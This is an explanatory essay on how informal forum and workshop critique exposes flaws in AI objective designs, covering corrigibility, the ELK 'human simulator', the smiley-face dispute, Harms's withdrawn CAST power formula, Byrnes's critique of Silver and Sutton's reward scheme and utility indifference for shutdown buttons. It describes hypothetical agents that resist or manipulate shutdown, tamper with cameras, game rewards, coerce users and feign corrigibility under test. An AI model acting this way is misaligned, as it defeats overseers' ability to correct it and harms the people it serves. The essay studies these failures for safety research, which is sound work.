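# How Informal Critique Finds Flaws in Proposed AI Objectives

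## What is criticised, by whom, and what counts as a flaw

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. Part of it consists of objective designs, which are proposals for what developers should build or train an AI to pursue, including rules for shutting it down and overseeing its work. Once someone publishes a design, other researchers look for flaws in it, mostly in forum posts, comment threads, conversations, workshops and contests. "Informal critique" here means all criticism outside journal refereeing. The proposer puts a design forward and the critic looks for its flaws, though they are often the same person.

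### Utility functions

Many designs take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent (any system that chooses actions) rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it weights each number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

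Here P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The sum is over all possible outcomes, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she leaves it at home, she ends up either wet (utility 0) or dry with her hands free (utility 10), so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, so she takes it. If the utilities were instead 2 for wet, 4 for dry with the umbrella and 8 for dry without it, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against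 4 for taking it, so she would leave it. A designer can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still get the wrong behaviour if the sizes of the utilities are wrong.

Unlike the walker, who cannot change the weather, an AI can often change the odds it faces. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a forum post that explains the mathematics through casino games, starts from a gamble that pays $100 or $10 with equal probability, worth $55 on average. A gambler who cares only about the average should give up $10 of the larger prize to raise its probability to 75%, because the gamble is then worth $70. By the same arithmetic, an AI can have a reason to interfere with its own shutdown button whenever its utility function assigns different values to being shut down and carrying on.

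Philosophers dispute whether all rational preferences fit this theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), covers four challenges, including risk-aversion and goods that can't be compared on one scale. Critics of AI designs mostly need only the more modest claim that if a proposer writes down a utility function and stipulates an agent that maximises it, anyone can work out what the agent would do.

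### Corrigibility and oversight protocols

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction or shutdown by the people responsible, without resisting or manipulating them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible agent in *Corrigibility* (2015). It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

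These demands are hard to meet because an agent can usually get more of whatever its utility function rewards by staying switched on with that function intact. Soares and colleagues thought the obvious remedy, subtracting points for deceiving people or blocking the button, was unpromising. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for ways of doing so that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They compared the remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

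An oversight protocol is a procedure for judging AI work that people could not check unaided. The Alignment Journal, a research journal that began inviting papers in 2026, lists debate between AI systems as one method. Another line of work starts from a story about a diamond in a vault, told by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI runs the vault's defences. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they approve or reject each plan by looking at what the AI predicts the security camera will show. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the predicted picture still looks fine. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a way to ask the AI's prediction model whether the diamond is really there and get an honest answer.

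### Why researchers examine designs on paper

Programmers usually find faults in software by running it. Soares and colleagues pointed out that this works for ordinary AI systems because programmers who discover a bug can stop the system and change whatever they like. A much more capable system might be able to prevent them. If a fault in its objective shows up only once the system is that capable, there may be no chance to repair it, so Soares and colleagues wanted to understand the problem before anyone built such a system.

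Tests on existing models are of limited help, because methods that work on today's systems may stop working as systems become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives this as a reason for funding alignment research. Because they were uncertain about future AI, Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would work even in the worst case. This standard also makes methods quicker to criticise, since thinking of one way a method could fail generally takes less time than measuring how it behaves.

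The critic examines a simplified picture of an AI, and the picture may be wrong. Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to attach their shutdown button to a real machine, and thought the eventual theory of corrigibility would probably look nothing like theirs. Christiano and colleagues expected to need experiments eventually. A design that survives criticism on paper has passed an early test that takes little effort to run.

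### Where the criticism happens

Much of the public record is on two websites. LessWrong is an open discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, which the same team launched in 2018, is a more selective site for alignment researchers. According to the forum's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, several hundred researchers had by then contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. Only 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review, and working on alignment for a living did not guarantee membership. Everyone else could submit a post to the forum and wait a few days for a decision, or write on LessWrong, where members might promote a good post or comment to the forum. Standards for content were looser than those for membership, and any thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab was welcome.

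Workshops are the other regular meeting place. *Corrigibility* first appeared at one in Austin in January 2015, and the *London Alignment Workshop* of March 2026 was the latest in a series that had already been held in five cities. Critique also happens in contests, which offer prize money. Private conversation is harder to trace, though acknowledgements give some idea of it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, thanked four people for discussions that outsiders cannot read. Some of the closest reading is done by people commenting on unpublished drafts, so a well-connected author probably gets more checking than the public threads show.

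A journal editor picks the referees, who usually report in confidence, and then accepts or rejects the paper. Forum critics volunteer and argue in public, so readers can follow the whole dispute. But the Alignment Journal's founders believe that public review makes authors and reviewers less honest with each other and more combative, and they plan to keep their journal's review discussions confidential.

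Nobody on a forum has to check a post, so a lack of comments is very weak evidence that the post is right. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* describes what happened when the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author published a long technical piece on a problem it describes as "open" for years. More than five weeks later, the piece had no comments. One reader then explained that he had meant to study it, put it off because of the dense notation, and forgot. The post's author looked through about 200 other posts and found more that had upvotes but no comments on the forum. Three volunteers had been writing in-depth reviews of forum posts at the time, but the project lapsed because none of them had enough time for it.

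The Alignment Journal's founders similarly think that informal review in general is very fast and gives a few papers deep scrutiny, but that all except the most popular work often lacks expert attention. One might discount their view a little because they are starting a competing venue, but the neglected posts support it. Their remedy is to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. The journal also asks for counterexamples and refutations, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

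The last difference is that no editor on a forum declares a design sound or unsound, and someone can raise an objection years after the post. Whether a design counts as broken depends on how convincing readers find the objection, and they may go on disagreeing.

### One round of critique

Most exchanges follow roughly this order, although people often skip steps or go back:

1. The proposer states a rule and claims something for it.
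2. The critic looks for a counterexample, a specific case in which the design satisfies its stated rule and still behaves badly.
3. Other people check whether the case is possible and whether it really satisfies the rule.
4. The proposer patches the design (changes it to remove the flaw), narrows the claim or withdraws it.

Christiano and colleagues turned this into a research method. They describe it as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", and they play both parts in their report.

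In the first round the builder adds a component called the reporter to the vault's prediction model. The reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People cannot supply correct answers for the complicated plans, so the builder trains the reporter only on easy cases, in which a weak AI ran the vault and anyone could see what had happened. The builder hopes that a reporter trained to answer correctly in easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

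In reply, the breaker describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the prediction model's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data cannot distinguish them. When a clever plan tampers with the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The breaker only needs to show that the builder's method does not rule out the human simulator, not that training would produce it.

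To make the case precise, the authors assumed that the prediction model and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They admitted that no real model will be that tidy. But they argued that the case is still a fair test, because the assumption is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and a method meant to work in the worst case has to work there too. They also thought it odd to suppose that a method would fail on a simple predictor but succeed on a messy one.

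This seems right for the claim they were testing, but how much a counterexample shows depends on how strong the claim is. If the builder had claimed only that the method usually works, the same case would have shown much less, because nobody knows how often training would produce a human simulator.

A counterexample can also fail because it is impossible. For example, an AI cannot simulate the whole physical world in full detail, including the computer it is running on, so a critic whose case depends on this has to find a version that does not. The objection that "training might produce something unexpected" is too vague, because it is true of every design and so gives no reason to prefer one to another. The human simulator was a good objection because it was a specific bad behaviour, with an explanation of why the training would not remove it.

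Playing the builder again, Christiano and colleagues tried richer training data, and then changes to training that would favour an honest reporter even when the scores tied. They found these insufficient too and left the problem open.

### Three kinds of flaw

A design has a formula flaw when it rewards harmful behaviour even though all its stated assumptions hold. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it puts in the bin can score without limit by repeatedly emptying the bin and refilling it. Soares and colleagues gave a worse case, an agent whose goal is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It would have a reason to find out which drugs produce the most satisfaction, and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Better sensors or more computing power would only make it more effective at pursuing that goal.

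An assumption gap occurs when a safety proof is correct but depends on a condition that may not hold in use. A proof that the robot halts whenever the stop signal reaches it gives no protection if the robot is in a cellar with no reception. Proposers sometimes point out such gaps themselves. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already had a utility function describing safe shutdown, but said in a footnote that this was unrealistic. For example, if an AI is halfway through putting up a building when someone presses the shutdown button, it is not obvious whether the AI should stop the heavy machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the building down.

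A design has a feasibility gap when it needs a computation or a check that nobody can carry out. For example, a rule might let a robot move only after its owner has reviewed every consequence of the move. The rule may be safe, but no owner could complete the review, so the robot would never move. In the shutdown problem, one simple way to balance the incentives depends on how much utility the agent can expect if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues noted that the programmers may not know that figure when they build the agent.

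Which of these kinds of flaw a critic has found depends partly on what the proposer wrote down. In the vault example, if the rule is "choose the plan whose predicted picture looks best" and the proposer promises a safe diamond with no conditions attached, camera tampering is a formula flaw. If the proposer had listed "the camera shows what is in the room" as a condition, the same tampering would be an assumption gap. The AI would behave identically in both cases, but the remaining work would differ. A formula flaw requires a different rule, whereas an assumption gap might close if engineers can make the condition true and keep it true against an AI with a reason to undermine it. A feasibility gap requires a more practical substitute, which critics then have to examine from the beginning because the original argument for safety may not apply to it.

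When researchers call a design "broken", they normally mean that a particular claim about it has failed. Other claims about it may still hold, and the design may still be worth using. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to one training method after another, but still thought that even some of the simplest approaches would play a part in a practical attempt at alignment.

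## Finding the behaviour that a formula rewards most

The simplest way to look for a formula flaw is to ignore what the proposer hoped the agent would do, assume the agent can do almost anything, and work out which behaviour would score highest and whether it is harmful.

The assumption of great power matters because a weak agent may be unable to carry out the harmful behaviour. Suppose a robot earns a point for each smiling face its camera sees. If it can only tell jokes, its best plan is to tell good ones, and it might earn 20 points at a party of 20 people. With a printer, it could earn 1,000 points by printing 1,000 pictures of smiling faces. Someone who had only watched the robot tell jokes would probably have approved of the formula, which is the same in both cases.

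### Smiling faces

An early dispute of this kind concerned a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling AI with fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned ability into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine was doing and unhappiness discouraged it.

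Hibbard had already applied the critic's test to one version of this. He warned that reducing the machine's values to a single number, such as average human happiness, might reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed, but he didn't turn this into a formula.

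In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, applied the test to the main proposal. He asked whether a network trained on human smiles would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, and a superintelligent AI took its values from that network, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The AI could fit in more faces by making them smaller.

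Hibbard (2006) objected in an email on 5 June that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that is more accurate than any human and will not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. He also complained that the chapter moved straight from his words to a story about neural networks at the US Army, though he had never proposed using neural networks. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he added that reinforcement learning (training an agent by rewarding what it does well) is a general framework, and that Yudkowsky had confused it with one kind of network.

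Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day. He said that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had picked Hibbard's because it was published. He thought the problem applied to training by examples and rewards in general, and that a proposer could always answer the objection by appealing to an unspecified better algorithm. On 7 June Hibbard replied that a few cases involving primitive networks did not demonstrate a general problem.

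Hibbard was right that the smiley faces would fool only a poor recogniser. But for his defence to work, the recogniser had to be right about everything a superintelligence might make, including things made to trigger it, and not just better than people at reading ordinary faces. He had no method for building such a recogniser.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, later conceded a different flaw, that the AI would get the most reinforcement by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. This flaw would remain even if the recogniser never made a mistake, because the modified people really would be satisfied. He credited the general problem to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. He also said that a newer design of his own had replaced the old one, and called the smiley-face argument moot. He never accepted Yudkowsky's counterexample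 about what would score highest, but the behaviour that he agreed would score highest was also bad.

### A formula for human power

Hibbard described his reward in words, so critics could disagree about what the machine would count as happiness. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a formula for part of his own proposal, which let a critic calculate what it rewarded.

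Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, introduced a series of posts on "corrigibility as singular target", or CAST. He wanted developers to train an AI to be corrigible and to give it no other ultimate goal. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, this rules out even moral values and a separate goal of harmlessness. Harms thought of corrigibility as a single, fairly simple property that people can grasp intuitively, and he also tried to measure it. His measure starts from a person's power, meaning how much better things go by the person's values when the person acts on those values rather than on randomly chosen ones.

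Harms later simplified the formula by assuming that people's actions show exactly which values they are acting on, and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. It then becomes:

power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

The parts are:

- v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn separately at random from a fixed range of possible values called Q. Each works like a utility function.
- f is the AI's policy, its rule for what to do. It takes the person's real values first and the values shown by the person's actions second, and produces an outcome.
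- v(f(v′, v)) covers a person who really holds v′ but acts on v. It is the worth of the resulting outcome according to v.
- v(f(v′, v′)) covers a person who holds v′ and acts on it. It is the worth of that outcome, again according to v.
- E means the average over all the possible draws of v and v′.

Harms subtracted the second term so that the person's power is zero when the AI ignores what they do, since the two outcomes are then the same. He drew the values from Q rather than from the AI's best estimate of what this person wants, so that the AI would follow the person's actions even if it knew the person's mind perfectly.

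To see what the formula rewards, suppose that Q contains two equally likely sets of values. People with values A value turning a piece of land into a park at 1 and turning it into a lake at 0. People with values B want the lake and place no value on the park. Both groups value a poisoned wasteland at −10.

An obedient AI builds whatever the person requests through their actions. A ruinous AI first checks whether the request matches the person's real values. It builds what the person requested if the two don't match, and poisons the land if they do. Each row below is equally likely.

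| Draw | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|
| v = A, v′ = A | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v = B, v′ = B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v = A, v′ = B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| v = B, v′ = A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so poisoning the land doesn't lower the AI's score. When they differ, the first term describes someone whose actions don't match their real values, and the AI obeys. In the second term, the person acts on their real values and the AI poisons the land, which adds 10 to its score because of the minus sign. A worse disaster would raise the score further. If the wasteland were worth −1,000, the ruinous AI would score 500.5.

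The matching case is the normal one in practice, because people generally act on the values they have. Someone who wants a park asks for a park and gets a wasteland. The AI obeys a person whose actions don't match their values, but that person exists mostly as a hypothetical inside the formula. Harms expected that an AI following the formula would make itself incorrigible, take over and turn as much of the universe as possible into something abhorrent to people with typical values, perhaps including torture.

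He originally reasoned that the AI could do little harm through the second term, because there it has access only to v′ and so cannot target the outcome that scores worst under v. He also thought an AI that failed to serve the values shown by people's actions would lose points in the first term. He had overlooked a policy that compares its two inputs and behaves differently when they match. Such a policy can do harm without access to v, because some outcomes are terrible by nearly every set of values in Q.

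### The patches

The obvious fix is to delete the second term and maximise only the average of v(f(v′, v)). In the example, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the ruinous AI scores −4.5, which removes the original flaw. But Harms saw a new problem when people's actions do not clearly show what they want. The AI would then do best by serving the values most typical in Q. If most of those values favour an AI that gathers power to serve them, it might start gathering power before anyone had given it a clear instruction. Harms found this worrying, even though the AI would still have a reason to offer people a better way to state their preferences.

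His other patch keeps the subtraction and draws a third set of values, v*, to stand for the person's real values in the second term:

power* = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v*, v′)) ]

Real values and actions now match only by chance in both terms, so the AI gains nothing by checking whether they match. The obedient AI scores 0.5 and the ruinous AI scores 0.25. But the formula still subtracts one term from the other, so damage that lowers both equally cancels out. An AI that builds whatever people ask for and also does damage that everyone values at −10 scores 0.5, the same as the obedient AI that does no damage.

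Harms also objected that this version was more complicated and did not seem to capture what people mean by power. It assumes that the person's real values are hidden from the AI, which may not be true. He noted that designers could not rely on this assumption, because nobody can predict how the AI would behave if it were false. They would have to teach the AI to ignore those values.

He discarded the formula and kept it only as a cautionary tale. He concluded above all that people should not trust his mathematics, and he recommended extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values. That seems a sensible response to the patches as well as the original, because he had already been confident once about how an AI would maximise one of these formulas, and each patch raised the same question.

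### How the error came to light

Harms published the formula on 9 June 2024 and withdrew it 528 days later, on 19 November 2025. That interval is one possible measure of how quickly critique works, although he may have found the error some time before he announced it. He found it while working through a toy problem that a forum user, Towards_Keeperhood, had asked him to try. As far as he could tell, no other researcher who had read the work had noticed it.

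The work did have capable readers. Harms thanked eight people for early feedback, including Nate Soares, lead author on *Corrigibility*, and a ninth for working closely with him on the research. But it is unclear how many of them checked this formula, which appears in one post of a long series. Harms said that not many people had scrutinised the mathematics, and that he knew of no other MIRI researcher who had seriously vetted it. One later reviewer praised the series highly but had paid little attention to the formalism, and doubted that it mattered for how developers now build AI.

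Harms had also told readers not to rely on the measure. He called it "faux" corrigibility in the post's title, criticised it at the end, and wrote in his overview that it almost certainly failed to capture what he meant. These warnings were correct but general, and none pointed to the minus sign. They may have given readers a reason to skip the algebra.

In his own checks on simple settings, including a variant of the shutdown-button problem, the measure had seemed to produce corrigible behaviour. Checking that a formula favours good behaviour over a few obvious alternatives is easier than searching for the policy that scores highest, and only the search would have exposed this flaw. Once someone has described the ruinous policy, working out its score takes a few lines of arithmetic. A proof assistant could not have come up with that policy, though it might have rejected a formal proof that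 obedience was best.

### What Harms still defends

Harms withdrew the formula but not CAST, which developers could pursue with ordinary training and no formula. He still thinks corrigibility is the least bad target for anyone building an AI with general human-level abilities, though he would prefer people to wait until they are better at alignment. He argues that people may still be able to repair an AI that is almost corrigible, whereas an AI that almost shares human values could be catastrophic. He also thinks corrigibility is simpler to convey, and that if an AI had other goals as well, they might gradually override its corrigibility.

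Harms did become less optimistic about the repairs. CAST had relied partly on Paul Christiano's earlier idea of an "attractor basin". The idea is that a nearly corrigible AI should want to help people make it more corrigible, so small errors should shrink over successive rounds of correction, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, persuaded Harms that this view was too hopeful. The two held a public debate on corrigibility, posted five days before the withdrawal.

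In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) raises a separate objection, comparing the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. Tests will reveal leaks and drag, which the builder can fix. But the customer wants a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake test can reproduce that. The builder therefore needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and has to strengthen parts that never failed in testing.

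Gillen's equivalent of the storm for AI is a system that has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. It might discover that it no longer endorses a habit that had kept its behaviour good. Developers can fix visible problems before then, but after that the tests reveal no more problems to fix. Some fixes also hide the evidence. Training a model on examples of its own bad behaviour makes the behaviour go away, but developers do not know whether they removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test.

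Harms accepted this and added a related point, also from Gillen. The bowl is a picture of minds arranged by how corrigible they are, but engineers work by changing a program. A small change to the program can make a large difference to corrigibility, and even a slightly more corrigible mind might need a completely new design.

Gillen agreed that each repair improves the odds a little, but thought the benefit runs out quickly. In his view, training the AI slowly through each change in its situation would not help much, because an AI at that level could recognise a corrigibility test and pass it. Reading its written reasoning might reveal a few worrying thoughts, but he expected developers to train those away too.

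One commenter asked why the AI could not notice and report a problem while it was still on the developers' side. Gillen conceded this could sometimes happen, but thought a mind usually changes quickly once it considers the right question. Another commenter replied that people often lose their religion in stages, starting with a long period of suspicion. Gillen accepted the comparison and likened the developers to a pastor trying to catch the doubts early.

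This exchange weakens his conclusion that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached it by imagining many hidden faults and judging how likely each was, and he admitted that searching for faults could make the risk look larger than it is. The exchange doesn't affect his narrower point that the basin argument depends on people detecting and understanding errors that their tests may not show. That is an assumption gap, and no calculation can settle it the way four rows of arithmetic settled the formula.

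### A reward that the user can adjust

The last case is a training scheme from David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predicted that AI agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience and much less from human data. Such agents need a source of reward, and they pointed out that the world is full of measurable signals, such as profit, exam results and heart rate.

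They recognised that an agent pursuing only one signal would not reliably do what its user wanted. They suggested letting a neural network choose and combine signals according to the user's goal. If the user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to correct any mismatch. The agent would therefore pursue the measured signals, while the system changed which signals counted in order to please the user.

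Silver and Sutton presented this as a sketch of one possible approach. In a podcast, Silver said he did not claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research. He hoped a system that noticed human distress would change course long before it covered the world in paperclips, the standard example of an AI taking a harmless goal too far.

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning agents of this kind, replied in April with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), which takes the original paper's fitness example literally. A powerful AI could raise its score by forcing the user to exercise, threatening to kill them if they refused, and preventing anyone from switching it off. If the reward counted steps on a wearable tracker, the AI could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. An AI meant to teach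 someone Spanish over five years could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner.

Letting the user adjust the reward does not obviously help. Suppose honest coaching gets the user to 8,000 steps a day and the paint shaker registers 100,000. If the user halves the weight on steps, the rewards fall to 4,000 and 50,000, so the shaker still earns more. Byrnes imagined a system that could mix 100 signals in any proportion and called it "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because he thought every mixture led to dangerous behaviour. He acknowledged that the description was vague and that he might have misread it. If the user's satisfaction is itself the reward, the AI can force the user to report satisfaction, or alter the user until the reports are sincere. Hibbard had conceded the second of these flaws in 2012, and Byrnes cited the same paper by Dewey as evidence that researchers had known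 about such problems since 2011.

A user would complain about the paint shaker, and the developers would fix it. Byrnes agreed that this cycle works today and will keep working for some time. Like Soares and colleagues, he expected it to fail once an AI was capable enough to prevent the fix, for instance by hiding its intentions.

Several commenters disagreed. One suggested that developers would have to solve the problem for commercial reasons, because an AI that games its reward produces fake research and broken code, which would limit its capabilities too. Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that has to earn a billion dollars, and whose owner presses a reward button only after checking that the money is there. This would make the AI profitable without making it care about anyone, and it would work until the AI could seize the button. The commenter agreed that this could be dangerous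 if security failed, but was more optimistic than Byrnes that people could check an AI's work on alignment in the same way. Byrnes was doubtful because people had often found mistaken arguments about alignment convincing.

Someone else suggested that a sympathiser of Silver might reply that the sketch is incomplete, but researchers will be able to improve it before AI can cause catastrophic harm. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until someone finds one, though he guessed that it does, since some clever and ambitious people have good values.

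The most serious objection was to reading the formula literally. A reward function shapes an agent during training, but the agent may end up wanting something other than what the function rewards. One commenter argued that an AI would receive negative feedback for bullying people while it was still too weak to force them to approve, so the more likely danger was that it would learn some strange goal that fitted its rewards so far. Byrnes replied that a capable learner can revise what it learned early on, as a chess program that learns not to lose its queen can still discover when to sacrifice it. He added that these agents would keep learning after release, so they would eventually find the high-scoring strategies.

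But Byrnes had himself explained that people often avoid addictive drugs that their brains would reward, because they don't want to become addicted. A trained agent could similarly avoid the behaviour that scores highest, whereas Harms stipulated that the agent in the CAST formula maximises the score. Byrnes's examples show that the scheme does not ensure the reliable steering that Silver and Sutton wanted, but they give weaker support to his prediction that a friendly-seeming agent of this kind would almost certainly be pretending.

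Sutton replied to the post on X, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes added links to both replies on 25 April. In the comments, he said it would be "a big step in the right direction" if Silver conceded that the reward plan did not work and called the problem unsolved. He asked Silver and Sutton to publish any better plan with the reward function written out as pseudocode, so that others could look for ways to game it.

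## Testing designs for a shutdown button

Critics can test a design more thoroughly when someone has listed in advance what it must do. Soares and colleagues did this for the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable agent that lets people switch it off. They then tested several designs, including one by co-author Stuart Armstrong, and reported how each failed.

In their model the agent acts twice. After its first action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent sees which they did and takes its second action. The programmers have two utility functions. U_N scores the agent's normal work, but it is only a first attempt at saying what they want, so they do not trust it. U_S gives a high score for shutting down. The problem is to combine the two into a single function, U, so that the agent:

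1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. does not press it or cause anyone else to press it;
4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too;
5. otherwise maximises U_N.

### Joining the two functions

The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from working normally and 2 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance of a press. If it leaves the programmers alone, its expected utility is 6. Now suppose that talking them out of pressing the button lowers the chance of a press to 10%, but also lowers the utility of working normally to 9. The agent's expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it will talk them out of it.

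Raising the reward for shutdown creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent can expect 15 from leaving the programmers alone and 18.9 from spending 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 90%. Soares and colleagues thought this could be very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

If shutting down is worth exactly 10, the agent gains nothing by influencing whether the programmers press the button. But this holds only while its prospects stay the same. If the agent wins a lottery, normal work becomes worth more than 10 and it has a reason to block the button, while a setback gives it a reason to get itself shut down.

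### Utility indifference

Armstrong's idea, called utility indifference, was to adjust the reward for shutdown automatically as the agent's prospects change. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from an online reference site, credits him with the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. In the 2015 paper's version, U equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where a₁ is the agent's first action and

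f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

The first term is the utility the agent can expect from normal work if nobody presses the button. The second is the utility it can expect from U_S if somebody does. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so shutting down is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as normal work. If a lottery win makes normal work worth 50, f rises to 48 and shutting down is worth 50 too.

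Once someone has pressed the button, f is fixed, so the agent can only improve its score by doing what U_S rewards, which is shutting down. Before then, it will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues proved both results, but they also proved the less welcome result that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain nobody would press the button.

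### How the indifferent agent misbehaves

An agent that plans as if no one will press the shutdown button has no reason to prepare for a press. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines stop when someone presses the button, or save a little effort by leaving out that feature. If someone presses the button and the machines don't stop, U_S falls by 1,000.

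| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term f | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| U if somebody presses | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent prefers the machines that ignore the button, because f fully compensates it for the damage. However bad the damage is, the agent will not give up even 0.01 of U_N to prevent it. Nor will it give up that much to keep the shutdown code in its own program. Arbital credits this objection to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who also co-wrote the paper, and suggests being suspicious of any minus sign in front of a utility function. Harms drew the same lesson from his own formula in 2025. Soares and colleagues noted that another version by Armstrong avoided this failure but still made the agent act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

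The agent also has a reason to control when the button is pressed. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The correction term makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the agent plans as if the arm had ruled out tails. Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", which the philosopher David Lewis had criticised in a rival theory of rational choice.

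A coin and an arm are harmless, but the same incentive could lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless it wins. If the agent cannot reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that the programmers press the button. And if it expects them to press it after something the agent counts as good news, it has a reason to change the programmers.

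The 2015 paper mentions bad gambles only in passing, but a later forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, describes one in detail. The agent's U_N counts the paperclips that exist a year from now. It can place a sealed bet on whether anyone will press the button, and because nobody opens the bet for 364 days, it cannot affect whether they do. In the post, the agent stakes a million paperclips to win one. With smaller numbers, suppose that the bet pays 1 paperclip if nobody presses the button and costs 100 if somebody does, and that the odds are even. The true expected value is

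0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5

The indifferent agent plans as if nobody will press the button, so it values the bet at +1 and would accept even if the chance of a press were 99%. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would accept only if that chance were below 1 in 101.

These are all formula flaws. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning about the button might fix the coin problem. The lack of preparation looked harder to fix, because it comes from a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button will devote no resources to making its machines obey the button. Telling the agent to preserve its ability to shut down above all else would not work either, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

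### Changing how the agent reasons about the button

One alternative on Arbital gives the two possibilities fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press. The agent might maximise

0.75 × E[U_N | no press, a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press, a]

where a is its action. It then gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely. But suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if, and only if, the asteroid hits. Given that nobody presses the button, the asteroid must have missed, so the first term looks excellent. This is the coin and the arm again.

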